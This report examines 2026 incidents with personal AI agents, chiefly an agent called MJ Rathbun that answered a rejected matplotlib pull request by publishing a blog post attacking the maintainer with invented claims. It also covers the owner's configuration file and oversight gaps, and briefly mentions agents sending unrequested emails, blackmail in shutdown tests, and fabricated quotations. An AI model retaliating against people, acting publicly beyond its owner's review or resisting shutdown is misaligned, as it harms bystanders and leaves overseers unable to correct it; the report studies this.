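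AFP found a more harmful profile on the same site that probably does not belong in this category. "June Wu", the third most popular profile, used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. Chong told AFP that she felt "very vulnerable" and wanted the profile taken down. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought someone had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's photographs. If so, a human chose to impersonate her, and the agent only swiped on other profiles.

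An OpenClaw user with the handle Hormold wrote that their agent "accidentally started a fight with Lemonade Insurance" after misinterpreting something Hormold had told it. The agent's email led the company to reinvestigate a case instead of immediately rejecting it. Hormold's post appears on OpenClaw's *Shoutouts*, a page of praise from users.

The post is the only first-hand evidence. It doesn't include the email, the claim or the answer that the agent misread, and Lemonade has not publicly confirmed the account. Retellings have added details. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes an agent that "filed a legal rebuttal to an insurance denial without being asked", but Hormold doesn't mention a legal document or an agent acting without any prompt. Li's article cites a company blog for the story. If the post is accurate, the agent sent an unrequested email because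 it misunderstood its owner.

### How the owners reacted

Boyd blamed the software, calling it "half-baked" and telling Bloomberg that it had come out far too early. "I realised it wasn't buggy. It was dangerous," he said. He then added security patches to OpenClaw's code on his own machine. It is unclear whether these would prevent another flood of messages, since nothing in his account suggests that an attacker caused the first one.

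Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, replied that the program was unfinished and meant for "tech savvy people" who understood the risks. He rejected the complaint that he had released it too early, because he develops it in the open and anyone can take part. He believes the main security breaches come from users who don't read the guidelines. His account fits these cases poorly. Boyd is a software engineer, and Yue's job is to keep AI systems under control. In January, the guidelines' answer to whether the program would message random contacts began with "No".

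Yue nevertheless took the blame. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone on X asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, she replied "Rookie mistake tbh" and said that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident. For a day she was the most talked-about person at Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Her job was the obvious reason for the attention, and 404 Media put it in the headline *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. Her job probably also helps to explain why the stop phrases changed within days.

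Gu blamed himself as well. He wrote that the agent had followed his leftover configuration, with no hack or malfunction. He published a checklist for other owners and reassured his girlfriend. Perhaps he blamed the software too little, because he had tried to disconnect WhatsApp and the developers could have made disconnecting it once enough.

Luo and Hormold were calmer about what their agents had done. Luo said that he was looking for love, and objected mainly that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". He had not yet got a match from it. Hormold ended his post with "Thanks, AI", and OpenClaw's developers put the post on their website as an advertisement. If Lemonade had responded to the same email by closing the case for good, Hormold would hardly have been as grateful, even though the agent would have made the same mistake.

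## The attack on a matplotlib maintainer, February 2026

On 11 February 2026, an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, by name. Its owner was anonymous, so Shambaugh had nobody to ask about the attack. The agent used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun and called itself MJ Rathbun. A reader of Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, traced the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who specialised in crustaceans. The agent's website described it as a "scientific coding specialist" with a mission to improve open-source research software.

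### The pull request

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh had found a way to make a small part of it slightly faster. In several places, the library combines lists of numbers into a table with column_stack, a NumPy function that is slow because it interleaves the values in memory. Another function, vstack, copies each list in one piece, and swapping the result's rows and columns gives the same table without moving the data again. The replacement is only safe where the lists have matching dimensions, so someone has to check each case.

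Shambaugh described the change in issue 31130 as a "good first issue" and included the solution and benchmarks. Maintainers put this label on small, well-documented tasks so that new programmers can learn how the project works while doing something useful. Describing the change took Shambaugh longer than making it himself would have. He explained on The Shamblog that this teaching effort is wasted on "ephemeral AI agents".

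The agent submitted its version of the change as pull request 31132. The first attempt failed the project's automated tests, but a corrected version passed. The agent wrote in *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a blog post dated 10 February, that it should have tested the code before uploading it and that mechanical replacements are dangerous. It said it planned to wait for a review and look for more good first issues.

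The agent claimed a 36% speed-up, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds per run. It may not have measured this itself, since Shambaugh had already benchmarked the change for the issue, and the agent mentioned a script for checking safety but no timing test in its work log.

Shambaugh closed the request, saying the issue was "intended for human contributors". He did not review the code, which the agent later complained about. The decision was routine for him because matplotlib requires a person who understands each change and can answer for it.

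The project had tightened that rule over the previous year. In the version released with matplotlib 3.10.1 in 2025, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* told people to "be wary" of posting a language model's output as comments. By November 2025, it told them not to do it at all. Both versions required anyone who used AI on a code change to understand the change fully and be able to explain why it was correct. An agent working alone can't meet that requirement, because no person is there to understand the change.

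However, the November guide did not mention agents, and it described good first issues only as suitable for new contributors. An agent that had read only the guide could have concluded that it qualified. Shambaugh later pointed out that the agent would have learned otherwise from the comments under the issue.

The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to merge, no matter who wrote it. One reader told Shambaugh that he could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code for that reason, but the maintainers reached this conclusion only after he had closed the request.

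### The attack post

Shambaugh later compiled the account's GitHub activity. According to The Shamblog, the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack post eight hours in, which would be early on Wednesday 11 February. The agent said that only two hours passed between submitting the code and the start of a "full-on public battle". Both can be true if the agent was doing other things on Tuesday evening before submitting the code.

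That account is *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second blog post dated 11 February. It lists what the agent did after the rejection, with some of the commands, under the heading "Counterattack" and the headings before it:

1. The agent looked up Shambaugh's GitHub profile and searched for his issues and pull requests in matplotlib. It found at least seven merged pull requests that improved performance.
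2. It picked out one with a 25% speed-up to set against its own 36%.
3. It wrote the attack post and uploaded it with git, which published it on the agent's website.
4. It posted a link in the closed pull request. The first link had the wrong address, so the agent deleted that comment and posted another.

Other people saw the results of the last two steps. Willison (2026) reproduced the comment, which was addressed to Shambaugh and ended: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

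The attack post, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. The agent accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy for getting his own speed-ups merged while rejecting a larger one. It also accused him of prejudice against AI contributors, and claimed that he had felt threatened by a machine that could do his work and had "lashed out" to protect his "little fiefdom". The agent had also searched beyond GitHub for personal information about him, and used what it found to argue that he was better than this.

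Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that the agent ignored context and presented hallucinated details as fact. He doesn't list the details, but the account of his feelings is plainly one of them, since the agent had only a short closing comment and a list of his past work to go on. The theory also fails because Shambaugh had found this speed-up himself and offered it to others. If he had wanted to keep such work to himself, he could have made the change without opening the issue. Neither the agent's log nor the passages he quotes from the attack post mention his role in finding and sharing the speed-up.

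The comparison of 25% with 36% is not much better. The two figures come from different pieces of code, and a percentage doesn't show how much time a user would save or how hard the change is to maintain. The comparison is still persuasive because readers can understand it quickly but would need to read two pull requests to see what is wrong with it.

### Replies, an apology and more pull requests

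Tim Hoffmann, another maintainer, explained in the pull request why the project keeps some issues for newcomers. He also gave an economic reason, which Fuqua quotes in *Agentic Smack Down*: "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code." An agent can produce pull requests with almost no human effort, but a handful of volunteers still have to read each one.

Shambaugh's reply was long and gentle. He wrote that people and agents were still working out how to deal with each other, and that he would extend the agent grace and hoped it would do the same. He said a public accusation of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to a closed pull request and would normally earn an immediate ban, but he would hold off to see how the situation developed. He added that contributors who disagreed with a decision should start by asking for an explanation. He held whoever had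 deployed the agent responsible for its conduct, and asked agents not to lobby the project about its AI policy. He later said he wrote the reply mostly for future agents that might read the page.

The agent apologised in the thread and in another blog post, also dated 11 February. In the post, Rathbun (2026) conceded that the response had been "personal and unfair" and that it should have asked for clarification. The lessons in the post closely follow Shambaugh's reply. He had cited review burden, trust and community health, and the agent listed review burden, community goals and trust. A model given his reply could easily write such an apology, just as it had written the advice to "Fight back" in *Two Hours of War* under the same date. The apology is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would have behaved the next time someone rejected its code.

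Particle News reports in *Matplotlib Maintainers Rebuff AI Agent, Lock Discussion After Bot's Public Attack* that the maintainers then locked the thread to everyone outside the project, and that the attack post was taken down while an earlier copy stayed readable on GitHub. If the post was taken down, it may have been restored, since Shambaugh was still linking to it the following week.

Meanwhile the agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. Its owner let it run for six days after the attack before coming forward anonymously, as Shambaugh recounts on The Shamblog. The agent's GitHub profile then carried a notice that it would "cease all activity indefinitely", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

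### How readers and the press responded

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. He saw this mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less where people had read his account or the whole GitHub thread. He doesn't consider these commenters foolish, because the attack post was well made and emotionally compelling, and people can't check every claim they read.

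This estimate is a rough impression from Shambaugh, the target of the attack, and nobody has counted the comments systematically. Some commenters who took the agent's side may have believed that Shambaugh was an insecure hypocrite, while others may only have agreed that a project should judge code on its merits, a view many programmers already held. The reader who wanted Shambaugh to reject the code on performance grounds had evidently read his posts, and still called the agent a victim. So the estimate is reasonable evidence that the agent's post had sympathetic readers, but weaker evidence that people believed the invented parts.

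The most concrete damage to the public record came from Ars Technica, which published an article on the attack containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. He pointed this out, and the site withdrew the article on Friday 13 February. It later admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* covered the retraction and called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent, because people posing as agents had produced much of the activity on Moltbook.

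Shambaugh guesses that a journalist asked a chatbot for quotations, and that it made up plausible ones when it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI scrapers. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record". In its retraction, Ars Technica wrote only that the story had not met its standards, and some readers took this to mean that the attack had never happened as described. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and give the specific reason for the retraction.

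Even so, he thinks the episode shows accountability working. A named reporter had made a mistake, readers knew whom to be angry with, and more than 1,300 of them commented on the site's statement. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on MJ Rathbun while its owner was unknown.

Shambaugh also wondered how other AI systems would respond to the attack post, for example if a future employer asked ChatGPT to review his job application. He asked several chatbots to research the incident, but their safety filters often ended the chat, which he attributed to the sensitivity of the subject. Two readers suggested that, at least for Claude, the cause was that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with text that makes Claude refuse to continue. If they are right, his test doesn't show how a chatbot would treat the accusations if it could read them.

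The maintainer came through this fairly well, and he says most people would have been worse placed. By the time the post appeared, he knew its author was an AI agent, so he didn't have to worry that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had used AI coding agents himself and had been following OpenClaw. He had also been careful for years, limiting what he posted under his own name, removing his details from data brokers and freezing his credit reports. He had several free hours that day to draft a reply, which soon reached far more people than a coding agent's blog normally would. Someone who didn't know what OpenClaw was, or who had something embarrassing online under an old username, would have had a much harder time.

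### Whether the agent tried to force its code in

Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He calls it an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". A great deal of other software depends on matplotlib, so whoever decides what goes into it is a gatekeeper for that software too. Nothing suggests that this change was harmful, but the same pressure could in principle help someone get malicious code past a tired volunteer.

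Some of the evidence supports him. The agent posted its link in the closed pull request, where the maintainer who could reopen the request would see it, and told him to judge the code. In *Two Hours of War*, the agent also planned to watch whether he responded or "doubles down", and to consider appealing to the other maintainers if the gatekeeping continued. These actions and plans suggest that the agent hoped to change the decision.

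But the same list of next steps does not include getting the code merged. The other two items are to keep contributing to open source and to document future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights". The log presents the attack as a counterattack and as a permanent public record of bad behaviour. When the maintainers stood firm, the agent apologised and moved on to other projects. On balance, the attack looks more like retaliation and a campaign against the policy than a plan to get one speed-up accepted. Shambaugh's phrase "bully its way into your software" is a possible reading of the comment in the pull request, but it claims more than the record shows.

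A maintainer who has read about the attack on Shambaugh might hesitate before closing another agent's pull request, regardless of what MJ Rathbun was trying to achieve.

Blackmail, by contrast, is a threat to do something harmful, typically to reveal a secret, unless the victim complies. Shambaugh brings it up because AI models at Anthropic had threatened to expose extramarital affairs to avoid being shut down, in internal tests that the company called contrived. He then writes that this is "no longer a theoretical threat", and the note at the top of his later posts warns of agents "executing blackmail threats".

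The matplotlib agent made no such threat. It publicly shamed Shambaugh, using his public contributions and whatever else it found on the open web. It published everything straight away, which left it nothing to bargain with, and it set no condition for keeping quiet or taking the post down. Shambaugh asks what an agent could have made him do if it had found something compromising. That is a fair worry about the future, since the research would be much the same, but blackmail is a different act, and this case is not evidence that personal agents have started committing it.

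### What matplotlib, GitHub and Shambaugh did next

By 23 February, matplotlib's guide strictly forbade people to use bots or agents to post AI-generated content to issues or pull requests, and warned that the project might ban offenders or report them to GitHub. Matteo Golin, a contributor to the operating system Apache NuttX, preserved the wording by proposing that day that NuttX adopt the policy almost word for word. It is unclear whether matplotlib's maintainers added the rule before or after they dealt with MJ Rathbun.

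Replying to Golin, Jehudi (2026) considered the ban on agents too strict. A person might write the code and have an AI tool explain it to reviewers, which would especially help non-native English speakers, and letting a bot submit the result would be a natural next step. Jehudi proposed penalising only low-value contributions. This would be fairer to careful users, but maintainers would have to read each submission to judge its value, which is the work they are trying to reduce.

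By June 2026 the maintainers had made the policy stricter for agents and in some respects more relaxed for people. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now allows people to use AI tools to understand existing code, get ideas, and proofread or translate their own comments. Agents may not open issues, submit pull requests or comment. The guide itself now includes the rule that MJ Rathbun could have missed in November, under which the maintainers close any AI-generated pull request for a good first issue. The form for new pull requests also has a question about whether and how the contributor used AI.

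These rules work best against agents that are open about being AI. MJ Rathbun was easy to identify as an agent because of its website. An agent whose owner had told it to pass as a student would leave the disclosure box empty, and the maintainers would have to guess from its writing whether it was an AI.

GitHub has acknowledged the flood of low-quality AI contributions as a serious problem and published plans to help maintainers. But matplotlib has to ask contributors about AI use on its own form, so GitHub was apparently not supplying that information in June. The problem is much wider than this case. In January, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended payments for bug reports because of poor AI-generated submissions.

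On The Shamblog, Shambaugh calls for rules that go further. He wants AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, owners to be liable for what their agents do, and platforms to have a duty to enforce these rules. He published the agent's activity data for others to study and has kept speaking about the case. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* profiled him in mid-2026.

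No such rules were in place in February, so to find the owner he could only post an appeal on his blog. He asked whoever ran MJ Rathbun to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove they ran it by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. He most wanted to see the history of its SOUL.md.

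## Why the matplotlib agent attacked, and what its owner did

Six days after the attack post, MJ Rathbun's owner anonymously published an explanation on the agent's website. Only someone with access to the site could have uploaded it, so the writer very probably controlled the agent. The owner's word is the only evidence for almost everything else in the explanation.

### The owner's account

The owner set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. According to passages that Shambaugh quotes on The Shamblog, its main job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. It had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the owner's files. The owner switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. As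 a result, no provider is likely to have a full record of the agent's prompts, and it is unclear which model wrote the attack post.

The virtual machine protected the owner from the agent. It gave no protection to the people the agent dealt with on GitHub.

The owner told the agent to create scheduled runs for almost everything and to manage them itself. In these runs it checked GitHub for mentions of its name, looked for new projects, changed code, submitted the changes and answered comments. The owner also told it to build a website and blog often about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub. This was convenient for the owner, who could read the blog instead of getting messages.

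The owner's messages were mostly short, such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the owner usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". If that is accurate, the agent sometimes checked with its owner, who told it to stop asking.

Public records support the harmless parts of this account, but none cover the private messages. On 12 February, before the owner came forward, Rathbun's GitHub profile described a mission of finding small bugs in scientific code. It also listed the agent's copies of RDKit, dftd4 and metatrain, three packages used in chemistry and materials science.

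The owner denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile and denies reading the post before it went up. Between these denials, The Shamblog prints the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is almost certainly missing, because the owner has just said they don't know why the agent wrote the post, and Shambaugh treats the whole passage as a denial. Even with the "not" restored, the sentence is only partly true, because "respond how you want" is an instruction about how to respond.

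### How the agent's SOUL.md differed from the default

Shambaugh had asked for the history of the agent's SOUL.md. The owner published a single version. OpenClaw's default from about the same time survives in *SOUL.md* (2026), a copy that one user saved on 2 March with a few additions of their own. Leaving those additions out, the two files compare as follows:

| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
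|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Answers | Help, without filler phrases | Just answer, without filler phrases |
| Opinions | The agent may disagree and have preferences | The agent should have strong opinions and stop hedging |
| Difficulties | Try to work them out, then ask | The same, with swearing |
| Public actions | Be careful with "emails, tweets, anything public", and ask when in doubt | No rule |
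| Access to the owner's life | Behave like a guest | No rule |
| Opposition | No rule | "Don't stand down", and push back against humans or AI that bully or intimidate |
| Other people's mistakes | No rule | Call them out, with "charm over cruelty" but no sugarcoating |
| Free speech | No rule | Always support it, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution |
| Limits | Keep private things private, send no half-baked replies, take care in group chats | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." |
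| Manner | Concise or thorough as needed, neither corporate nor flattering | Brief, funny and free to swear |

Both files end with the same lines, which tell the agent that the file is its own to update and that it should let the user know about any change.

Much of the new tone matches the rewriting prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide, and the agent's file often repeats the prompt's wording. The prompt's line "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so" appears in the agent's file as "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so." The pronouns would switch this way if the owner pasted in the prompt and a model rewrote the file. The guide may not have been online by early February, but some version of the prompt was probably circulating.

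The default's warnings about public actions and group chats are missing from MJ Rathbun's file, perhaps because the same prompt tells the agent to delete every rule that sounds corporate. OpenClaw has since made the warning about public actions more specific. According to OpenClaw, its template still had the older wording in July, but by November it told the agent to check before taking public actions "nobody asked for".

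Four passages come from neither the default nor the guide: the line about being a God, "Don't stand down", the line about free speech, and the "only real rule" with its "fair game" ending. The God and free speech lines contain the mistakes "Your a" and "ammendment", so a person probably typed them.

"Don't stand down" has no spelling mistakes, but it is the only line with curly apostrophes in the copy on The Shamblog. Shambaugh noticed curly apostrophes in the owner's explanation and took them as a sign that the owner had used a word processor, since the agent's posts have straight ones. By the same reasoning, the owner may have written "Don't stand down" or pasted it in from somewhere else. This is only a hint, because copying can change apostrophes and some models produce curly ones.

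The owner says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and the free speech line appeared, and mentions that the agent spent time on Moltbook early on. An agent could pick up a slogan there and add it to its own file, but this one would have had to do so quickly. The owner's explanation covers "the last two weeks or so", according to bb88's extracts in *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*, so the agent had been running for little more than a week when it attacked Shambaugh. It should also have told the owner about any change, because the file still contained a rule requiring that.

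### From "Don't stand down" to a blog post

A scheduled run would have given the model SOUL.md together with the news that a maintainer had closed the pull request because the issue was for humans. "If you're right, you're right" could have focused the model on whether the code was correct, which it seemed to be, since it had passed the tests and appeared to be 36% faster. The file doesn't cover whether a maintainer may turn down correct code. The model could then have seen the refusal as a case of the file's warning about humans who "bully or intimidate", and followed its instruction to push back.

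Rathbun used similar language in its log of the attack. It listed as lessons that "research is weaponizable" and that it should not "accept discrimination quietly". This is decent evidence that the line influenced the post, but a model might have written the same thing without it. Before the owner released the file, Shambaugh had described on The Shamblog how a mission to improve open-source code, combined with default lines such as "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking", could lead to an indignant attack. He left out the default's warning about public actions, though that warning might have made an attack less likely.

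A day after the attack, the agent reversed its position. In *Navigating Open Source as an AI Assistant*, dated 12 February, Rathbun (2026) wrote that it did not force its way into projects that didn't want it and would look elsewhere. The owner later published SOUL.md with "Don't stand down" still in it, so the model presumably had that instruction in its prompt on both days. Between the attack and the 12 February post, Shambaugh had replied, many other people had criticised the agent, and the owner had told it to be more professional. The instruction probably made an attack more likely, but it did not make one inevitable.

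Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training). He quotes the blogger Theahura, who suspects the lines about being a god and about free speech, but also calls the configuration "very tame".

The rule "Don't be an asshole" should have prevented the post, which speculated about a volunteer's insecurities and put his full name in the title. But the rule forbids being a kind of person, so the model had to decide which actions it covered. Once the model had described the refusal as discrimination, it could describe its own post as a fair protest, as angry people often do. The rule against leaking private information didn't apply because the agent had used public sources, and everything else was "fair game". A narrower rule, such as never writing about a named person without asking, would have left less to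 interpret.

If the owner is telling the truth, this case fits better among those in which an agent carried out an open-ended instruction in a way its owner didn't want than among those in which an agent broke an explicit one. If the owner wrote "Don't be an asshole", the agent arguably did break an explicit instruction, which would make this one of the clearest incidents. But it is not known who wrote that line, and the second sentence after it permits nearly everything.

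Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tested an agent with this SOUL.md. A useful one would show many copies of a model the same closed pull request, remove "Don't stand down" from the file for half of them, and compare how often each group attacked. It still wouldn't reproduce the incident exactly, because the original prompt also included the agent's own notes and it's uncertain which model the agent used.

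### Shambaugh's odds

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh gives three explanations and a probability for each:

- **The agent acted unprompted (75%).** The owner didn't order, review or approve the post. Either the owner had written a combative SOUL.md or the agent had gradually edited it into one. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two.
- **The owner directed it (20%).** The owner told the agent to write the post, or saw it coming and approved.
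- **A human posed as an agent (5%).** A person wrote the post, or got it from a chatbot and published it under the agent's name.

Much of his evidence shows that a model wrote the text but reveals little about whose idea the post was. The agent researched Shambaugh and wrote posts of about a thousand words faster than a person could. The posts contain invented facts and have the dashes, bold type and short lead-in questions typical of AI prose, whereas the owner's writing rambles and has spelling mistakes. But an owner who typed "write something exposing this guy" would have got the same speed, style and errors.

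There is less evidence on whether the agent attacked unprompted or was ordered to. In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes on The Shamblog, the agent wrote that it had received corrective guidance only after the incident, and that it had been deployed by "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the agent's own GitHub account. Shambaugh calls the comment confused and puts little weight on it.

He also argues that a troll would not have apologised and then left other maintainers alone, and that nobody could have expected the post to go viral. These are reasonable arguments that the owner wasn't seeking attention, but they are weaker evidence that the owner wasn't simply annoyed about the rejection. He takes the post staying online after the apology as a sign that the owner wasn't around, but the owner described receiving reports about the reaction and answering at least one.

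On the other side, the owner is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and could have invented the SOUL.md. The agent published a nearly identical copy in its own post, but the owner controlled that account too, so the match is weak evidence that the file is genuine. The owner may have waited in order to hide having ordered the attack, or may just have been embarrassed or curious.

Money is another possible motive. Somebody created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN within two hours of the story becoming popular on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Shambaugh thinks opportunists were probably responsible. *About MJ Rathbun*, on the agent's website, does mention exploring ways to earn cryptocurrency to pay for more access to models. Still, someone planning to profit from a new coin would be unlikely to rely on a closed pull request becoming international news.

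The main support for the idea that a human posed as the agent comes from Moltbook, where researchers at Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity. Shambaugh points out that the figure may include people who prompted real agents. People also had much more to gain from posing as agents on Moltbook, where a good performance drew attention, than from pretending to be a bot that fixes small bugs in chemistry software.

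### What 59 hours of activity can show

The best public evidence is the record of when the account was active. A reader, Robert Lehmann, sent Shambaugh a spreadsheet showing how to collect the account's GitHub activity, and Shambaugh used the method to compile the full 59-hour record. He also plotted the activity by time of day, but found that the pattern mostly reflected when people in the United States were writing to the agent.

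He first described the record as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was running the account, which is a weaker claim. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose someone first considers the three explanations equally likely, then estimates how probable such a record would be under each.

An unattended agent on a timer could easily produce it, so say 0.50. An agent whose owner ordered one post would have kept the same timer. Say 0.40, in case a hands-on owner would have left more irregular gaps. A person with no agent would have had to work through most of three nights, so say 0.01. Multiplying each starting weight by its estimate, then scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives:

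| Explanation | Starting weight | Probability of the record | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted unprompted | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 55% |
| The owner directed it | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 44% |
| A human posed as an agent | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% |

The probability of a human impostor drops from one in three to about one in a hundred. The odds between the other two explanations shift only from even to 5 to 4. A person could have used a simple script to post overnight, so 0.01 may be too low for the likelihood of the evidence given an impostor. Raising it to 0.10 gives the impostor explanation a 10% probability but leaves the other two at 5 to 4.

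Shambaugh put the probability of an unprompted attack at 75% and of an ordered one at 20%, which gives odds of nearly 4 to 1. In this example, the activity record accounts for only a small part of those odds. The rest has to come from the weaker evidence about motives or from how plausible each explanation seemed beforehand.

### The sceptics' case

People began to doubt the agent's autonomy within a day. Willison mentioned the scepticism on Hacker News, and thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but that prompting one to do it would also be trivial. Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* called the coverage a little more credulous than it could have been.

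The sceptics' main argument is that people write nasty posts every day and, when caught, often claim that someone hacked their account. They see "My agent did it" as a new version of that excuse, from someone who controlled the machine, the software and the login.

That is a good reason for suspicion, but the comparison is too broad. The activity record shows that software was running this account, which already had earlier blog posts. Another unreviewed post was therefore to be expected, and only its content was unusual. Other agents had also sent strangers hundreds of emails that nobody had specifically requested.

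Évelyne, a commenter on The Shamblog, suggests that the owner was playing the character of MJ Rathbun, felt hurt when Shambaugh rejected the character for being an AI agent, and retaliated under its name. Évelyne points out that the attack post differs sharply in tone from the rest of the agent's blog, and that Claude Opus, in Évelyne's experience, loses track in simpler role-play than this.

The tone may have changed suddenly because the owner rotated between models and a different one wrote the attack. The model had also just received a refusal, and none of the earlier posts responded to one. But a person who lost their temper and calmed down overnight would have left the same public record, and no public evidence can rule out a single private message from the owner. Shambaugh's 75% estimate for an unprompted attack seems a bit high on evidence this thin, though that still looks like the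 most likely explanation, since the owner's standing orders were enough to produce one.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the owner ordered the attack, because either way personalised harassment has become easy, effective and hard to trace. That is true for someone in his position, but the answer matters a good deal to other owners. If this owner ordered the attack, it was ordinary harassment rather than an accident they could learn from.

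### Which link would have stopped the post

If the owner's account is true, the attack depended on a combative character file, an order to blog, permission to reply without asking, and the lack of review before posting. Removing any one of these would have had a different effect.

The default SOUL.md would have given the agent a written reason to pause before posting in public, and it has no line about standing its ground, so an attack would have been less likely. But under the default, the agent only has to check when in doubt, and it would have been in doubt less often with an owner who kept writing "dont ask me".

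Without the order to blog, the agent would probably have had no website and no habit of writing about its GitHub encounters, so this post would very likely not have appeared. The agent could still have started a quarrel by making the same accusations in a comment on the pull request, but the maintainers could have hidden that comment, whereas they had no control over the agent's website.

Withdrawing the agent's permission to reply without asking might have changed little. The instruction "You respond, dont ask me" applied to comments on pull requests, and the agent could still have published the post under its separate order to blog. If it had asked about the closed pull request, the owner's usual answer would have been "respond how you want".

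Compulsory review is the only one of these changes that would have worked whatever the model did, because the software would have held every upload, including the post, until the owner approved it. Curtis, a commenter on The Shamblog who is building an agent with this feature, writes that the attack would have waited in a queue as a "pending draft". OpenClaw already had approval prompts in January, but owners had to turn them on.

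A review step would have helped only if the owner was willing to read the drafts. The owner had set up the blog to avoid messages, and might have approved everything unread or turned off the approval prompts after a few days. The owner's wish to be left alone explains the standing permission and the lack of review, and partly explains the blog. A stricter SOUL.md would have helped, but the owner still would not have been watching.

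### What the owner did afterwards

The owner learned of the negative feedback from the agent, after it had linked to its post in the pull request. "All I said was 'you should act more professional'," the owner writes. In that message, the owner didn't tell the agent to take the post down, correct it or leave Shambaugh alone.

In the GitHub comment quoted on The Shamblog, the agent said it had also received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". Providers charge for their models by the token, a unit of text. If the agent was right, the owner gave further instructions, perhaps later that week, and was partly worried about the bill. But the agent named itself as its own deployer in the same comment, so it may have made up the guidance too.

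The agent then ran for six more days, and the owner has not explained why. Shambaugh guesses that once the story went viral, the owner was too interested in the experiment to end it.

The owner eventually came forward but stayed anonymous. Shambaugh found clues to their location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the owner's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh, who had already described the harm in several posts, called the apology half-hearted.

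The owner also defended the experiment, arguing that at worst maintainers could close a pull request and block the account. Shambaugh had closed the pull request, and the agent responded by attacking him.

He asked the owner to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The agent stopped on 17 February. In a farewell on its GitHub profile, the owner told it that "we had good intentions, but things just didn't work out". The owner also announced there that they would permanently delete the virtual machine, which would destroy any transcripts on it, the best evidence of whether anyone had ordered the attack.

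## The agent that edited Wikipedia and protested its block, March 2026

In March 2026, volunteers on the English Wikipedia blocked an account called TomWikiAssist because an AI agent was running it. The agent then used Wikipedia, its own blog and Moltbook to complain about the editors, much as the matplotlib agent had protested a month earlier. This time the owner, Bryan Jacobs, gave interviews under his own name, so readers can compare his version of the instructions with the agent's.

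Jacobs is chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI software for financial modelling, but he seems to have run the agent as a private individual. The agent called itself Tom, or tom-assistant, and used Anthropic's Claude. According to its blog's home page, *Tom's Notes* (tom-assistant, 2026), it helped him with tasks, research and scheduling over the messaging app Telegram. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an article on a blog about Wikipedia, says the agent ran on OpenClaw, but the agent named NanoClaw, a similar program, in one of its posts. If the post is right, the agent's prompt may never have included OpenClaw's default rule about asking before public actions.

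### Three articles and a warning

The account edited pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and the agent says it wrote three articles. One covered Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the distant future. Another covered Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles. Anthropic uses this method to train Claude, the model the agent ran on. The third article covered scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems whose work people find hard to check.

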